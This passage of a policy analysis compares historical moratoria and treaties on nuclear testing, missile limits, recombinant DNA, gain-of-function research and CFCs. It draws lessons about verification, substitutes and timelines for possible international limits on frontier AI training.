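Underground tests continued for almost three more decades. The Soviet Union announced a halt in October 1991 and France in April 1992. That autumn Congress attached a nine-month halt to a spending bill, which President George H. W. Bush signed despite objecting to the halt. The law then allowed up to 15 more tests, though President Clinton conducted none, and from October 1996 it banned testing unless another country tested.

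This default rule favoured the ban because those who wanted more tests had to win a vote. The 1996 date also gave diplomats a target for a worldwide treaty, which they met with a week to spare. Negotiations had begun in Geneva in January 1994, at a conference that could act only by consensus. When the talks ended without consensus in August 1996, the treaty's supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September. Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty two weeks later.

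The treaty is still not in force. It requires ratification by 44 named states that had nuclear reactors in the 1990s, and nine of those ratifications are missing: the United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Iran and Egypt. The US Senate voted 51 to 48 against it in 1999, and approval required 67 votes in favour. Republican senators argued that the treaty would hamper work on the US arsenal and that other countries could cheat undetected, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Russia ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

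The informal ban has lasted much better than the 1958 moratorium. France resumed testing in 1995–96, with six tests, and China stopped in 1996. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea is the only country to have tested this century, most recently in 2017. The treaty's monitoring system already operates provisionally. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) calls it more effective than the negotiators expected.

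But inspectors can't visit a suspicious site until the test ban treaty enters into force. Early in 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a very small test in June 2020. The monitoring data are inconclusive, and nobody has the right to inspect the site. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, though none had followed by late September 2026. Russia also threatened to resume testing, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states’ refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026).

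An AI treaty can avoid the 44-state rule. Very few countries have frontier developers, so the treaty could enter into force once the United States and China ratified it. Inspections could also start during provisional application, so that the two countries could settle an accusation before both legislatures had approved the treaty.

### The missile agreement that outlived its expiry date

In May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against missiles and had no end date. The Interim Agreement, a five-year stopgap, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and capped the number on submarines. Congress approved the Interim Agreement by joint resolution, which needed only a majority in each chamber.

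Each country used satellites to count the other's launchers. Both promised not to interfere with those satellites or hide launchers from them, and a joint commission dealt with complaints. The agreement limited launchers because missile silos and submarines were visible in satellite images. The images could not show how many warheads a missile carried, and the agreement did not limit warheads. By 1977 the United States had roughly four times as many missile warheads as launchers. A limit on computing power would have a similar weakness, because training methods keep improving and developers can build more capable systems with the same computing power.

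The agreement expired in October 1977 with no successor ready, but both governments said they would keep to it while they negotiated. President Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside, and the Senate never voted on it.

Both sides nevertheless observed most of the limits for several more years. The Soviet Union removed missile tubes from older submarines as it launched new ones. The United States deliberately exceeded a SALT II limit in November 1986, when it equipped one more bomber with cruise missiles. START I, the successor that became law, took effect in December 1994, 22 years after the Interim Agreement. It limited warheads as well as launchers and allowed on-site inspections.

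The limits probably lasted because each government could see that the other was complying, and because breaking them would have started an expensive build-up. An AI agreement would be less likely to hold after it expired. A new missile submarine takes years to build, and satellites can photograph the yard, but a company could start a previously forbidden training run in an existing data centre on the day the limit ended.

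### Recombinant DNA

The moratorium on recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different organisms, began in 1971, when Paul Berg's group at Stanford postponed a plan to put genes from a tumour virus into a common gut bacterium. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes how rapid discoveries soon made a single laboratory's restraint largely ineffective. One of them, by a student of Berg's, made it much simpler to join pieces of DNA.

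In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. *Trust in Science* explains that one kind gave self-copying DNA new genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins, and the other joined such DNA to DNA from animal viruses. The signatories could not enforce their request. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), which compares the episode with AI, reports that scientists universally observed the moratorium, but nobody inspected laboratories, so the claim rests on the absence of any known violation.

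The general halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975, scientists met with lawyers and journalists at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced most of the halt with a scale of precautions. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, the main principle was that containment should match each experiment's estimated risk. Low-risk work needed little more than good laboratory practice, while riskier work needed sealed rooms or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. The scientists agreed to put off the most dangerous experiments.

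The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of this research in the United States, turned the principles into guidelines in June 1976. Following them was a condition of funding, so a university that broke them could lose its grants. According to *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*, NIH later relaxed the guidelines as scientists learned more about the risks, and other federal agencies adopted them.

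The guidelines did not bind companies that used their own money. In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to close this gap, but none passed. The public was worried, and *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how people often connected the research with older fears about engineering human beings. But scientists lobbied hard against a statute, no accident occurred, and new experiments suggested the danger was smaller than Berg's group had feared. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed its own ordinance in 1977, which also covered private laboratories.

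In April 1990, nearly 16 years after the letter, the European Community (the EU's predecessor) adopted a directive that brought binding law to most of western Europe. The directive required laboratories to assess the risks of work with genetically modified microorganisms and to notify the authorities. It kept Asilomar's idea of matching containment to risk.

People who want AI researchers to organise their own pause often cite Asilomar. The warning came from within the field, as it did when employees of AI companies wrote to the government in July 2026. But Berg's colleagues were mostly academics who depended on one public funder, and they gave up a few experiments for a few months. An AI company that stopped training would give up its main product to competitors, and no funding agency could punish a rival that carried on. The failed bills also suggest that a quiet period may not help legislation,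 since Congress had less reason to replace the voluntary rules the better they appeared to work.

### Experiments that make viruses more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other organism new or stronger abilities. Most of it is harmless, but a small part could make a virus deadlier or help it spread between people. In January 2012 a group of 39 influenza researchers paused experiments that might make H5N1 bird flu spread more easily among mammals. They planned to stop for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year, according to Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

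The US government imposed its own pause on 17 October 2014, after several accidents in federal laboratories. In one of them, workers had contaminated samples of a mild flu virus with H5N1. The government stopped funding research that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more contagious among them through the air. The pause would last until the government adopted a new policy, but agency heads could exempt research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

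Writing the policy took just over three years and involved two international meetings, a study of risks and benefits by a private contractor, and a report from an expert board. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework under which a departmental panel would review each risky proposal before the department funded it. This ended the pause for that department. Other agencies never wrote their own frameworks, so the pause still applied to them.

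The panel reviewed only four projects in seven years. But in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said that their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Epstein suggests that either the respondents misunderstood the definition or most of the research was escaping review. Both are plausible, because researchers and funders had to judge whether a proposal fell within the rule before the panel saw it. Executive Order 14409 has a similar problem with AI, since a developer decides whether to ask the government if its model is covered.

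Congress first legislated on this research in December 2022. It told the White House science office to maintain a review policy for federally funded work but let the office decide most of the content. A new policy followed in May 2024 and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump ordered officials to replace it and suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime.

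Trump's order allowed 120 days for the replacement. The United States Government (2026) published it on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The replacement bans federal funding for research that meets its definition of dangerous and sends uncertain cases to an independent board. The board can audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work isn't covered. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

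*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota, reported that the government planned to start in mid-November. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad definitions would obstruct work on infectious diseases. Definitions had already caused trouble under the 2025 order. *Discerning dangerous gain of function* notes that researchers and NIH officials reportedly struggled to apply that order's criteria consistently.

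None of these policies directly controls privately funded experiments at a company that takes no federal money. A footnote in the 2026 policy states that "additional statutory action is required" to stop those. Twelve years after the first federal pause, the government still relies mainly on its power as a funder. That power would do little to restrain frontier AI companies, which pay for training runs with money from investors and customers.

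### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would thin the ozone layer that protects people from ultraviolet light. They estimated that a 10% loss of ozone could cause as many as 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States, though nobody had yet measured any loss.

In March 1978, US agencies issued regulations banning CFCs from most spray cans. Sweden, Canada and Norway adopted similar bans. The bans were relatively cheap, because companies could use other gases or pump sprays and many customers had already switched. Regulators could enforce the bans by checking products and factories.

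The spray can bans left out refrigeration, foam and solvents. *How to Flip the Script for a Real Fossil Fuel Phaseout* describes how growth in other uses quickly offset the reductions from spray cans, while efforts at further cuts stalled for ten years. An early limit on one use can therefore do little to reduce the total. A rule that covered only publicly released AI models could similarly shift development toward models that companies use internally.

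Governments then agreed on the Vienna Convention of March 1985. It set up ways to cooperate and share data but required no cuts in CFCs, and Jehn (2026) thinks the lack of commitments made it easier to negotiate. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Talks on actual limits were harder because governments disagreed about how fast to cut and whether to limit production or consumption.

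Negotiators finished the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, nine months after formal talks began. It froze the use of the main CFCs and required countries to halve it by 1999. To enter into force, the protocol needed ratification by 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. It entered into force on 1 January 1989.

Members report how much they produce, import and export. They also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the agreement, so staying out was costly. Scientists can check the reports independently by measuring CFCs in the air, because the gases mix through the whole atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell.

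The Protocol also lets members speed up the cuts for a chemical already on the list without a new round of ratification. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that represents both richer and poorer countries can make the decision, which binds all members. Members used this procedure to bring forward the end of CFC production in richer countries, first to 2000 and then to 1996. Adding a new class of chemicals, as the Kigali Amendment did, requires ratification.

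In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency issued rules in 1988 under the existing Clean Air Act, and Congress wrote a full phase-out into the Act in November 1990. DuPont, the largest producer, with about a quarter of the world's CFC output, had stopped resisting and come out in favour of international limits in 1986. Its substitutes cost more, so it could sell them widely only if governments restricted CFCs.

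The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) credits the protocol's success to a mix of binding commitments, regular reporting, incentives and penalties, and suggests the same mix for cyber threats. Parts of the protocol's approach would suit AI. A few companies make nearly all frontier models, as a few made most CFCs, and a ban on selling advanced chips to countries outside an agreement would resemble the protocol's trade rule. But DuPont could sell a different refrigerant that worked just as well, whereas no AI company has a safe substitute for a more capable model. Air measurements can also reveal secret CFC production, but they can't reveal a secret training run.

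### Which conditions went with lasting rules

The last column counts from the start of each measure until a lasting, binding rule on the same subject.

| Measure | How long it lasted | How others checked it | What followed | Time to a lasting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958 | 2 years 10 months | Each side's own instruments | Partial ban, 1963 | 5 years |
| US nuclear test moratorium, 1992 | 34 years so far | Worldwide monitoring, no inspections | Comprehensive treaty, not in force | None yet between states |
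| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | 5 years, then informally until the 1980s | Satellites | SALT II, never ratified, then START I | 22 years |
| Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974 | 7 months | No inspections | US funding guidelines, then European law | 16 years in Europe, no US statute |
| Gain-of-function funding pause, 2014 | 3 years 2 months | Funding agencies | Case-by-case review, then a funding ban | 8 years, for federally funded work only |
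| CFC spray-can bans, 1978 | Absorbed into wider bans | National regulators | Montreal Protocol and US statute | 11 years for the treaty, 12 for the statute |

Substitutes seem to have mattered most. The nuclear powers gave up atmospheric tests when they could test underground, European laboratories could do most of their experiments in containment, and manufacturers could replace CFCs. But a substitute isn't enough by itself. The United States can maintain its nuclear weapons with computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, but the Senate still hasn't approved the comprehensive test ban. The closest thing to a substitute in AI is letting companies keep earning money from existing models while training is limited, as several of the pacing proposals would.

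Good verification was linked more clearly to compliance than to whether an agreement became law. The 1963 treaty depended on verification, but the comprehensive test ban has a far better monitoring system and is still not in force. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975, a month after Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). It is binding but has no formal verification system, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes it as notoriously violated. A binding treaty can therefore restrain governments less than an informal moratorium does if they can verify compliance with the moratorium.

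It also helped when only a few parties had to agree. Three governments could bring the partial test ban into force, but any one of 44 governments can block the comprehensive ban. The number of companies matters too, since DuPont's change of position would have mattered much less in an industry with hundreds of producers.

Visible harm helped demanding measures pass. Fallout led people to support a test ban, and ozone loss over Antarctica added to the pressure for deep cuts in CFCs. Recombinant DNA research caused no known accident, and Congress dropped its bills on the subject. The spray-can bans show that governments will sometimes act on a prediction alone if the measure is easy to adopt. The Hugging Face attack was visible but injured no one, so it probably makes less demanding measures, such as incident reporting, easier to pass than a cap on training.

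These conclusions rest on six measures, three of which involve the same two superpowers. All six are famous, and a moratorium that ended quietly is less likely to appear in any list. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, so six measures can't show which condition determined the outcomes. Chance and politics also mattered a great deal. Without the invasion of Afghanistan, the Senate might have approved SALT II, and the Interim Agreement would now look like a successful codification.

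### How far scholars accept the comparison

Most writing on AI treaties draws on nuclear arms control. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons regimes the strongest precedents because they combine legal duties with inspections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says effective verification has helped bring about past agreements and could do so again. The partial test ban supports this, since governments signed it as soon as they limited it to tests they could detect.

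Other scholars think the physical differences are too large. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that inspectors can detect nuclear material at a border because it is radioactive, while an AI chip gives off no such signal. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can check, while nobody has an equivalent test for whether an AI system will cause harm. The objection applies less to a cap on chips or computing operations, which can be counted. But a cap on what is easy to count can leave gaps, as when the SALT agreement limited missile launchers and both sides added warheads to their missiles.

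In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed nuclear technology under an international authority. The United States would have given up its bombs only once controls on everyone else were working, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. China could raise the same objection to a training cap that left US restrictions on its chip supply in place.

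Time may be the largest difference. The fastest of the six measures took five years to produce a lasting rule, and the nuclear non-proliferation system took decades. Haydn Belfield, who has compared that system with possible institutions for AI, accepts that building them could also take "years or decades". Mauricio Baker is more hopeful and thinks that, with preparation, governments could make checking AI about as manageable as checking nuclear arms. The final negotiations for the partial test ban and the Montreal Protocol were short because they followed years of talks, data and failed drafts.

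Michael Vermeer compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering as models for AI and concluded that none fits perfectly. Negotiators could instead combine parts of different agreements, such as START I's on-site inspections and the small number of ratifications the partial test ban required. They could also use the Montreal Protocol's voting rule to lower a compute threshold as training methods improve, without ratifying a new treaty each time.
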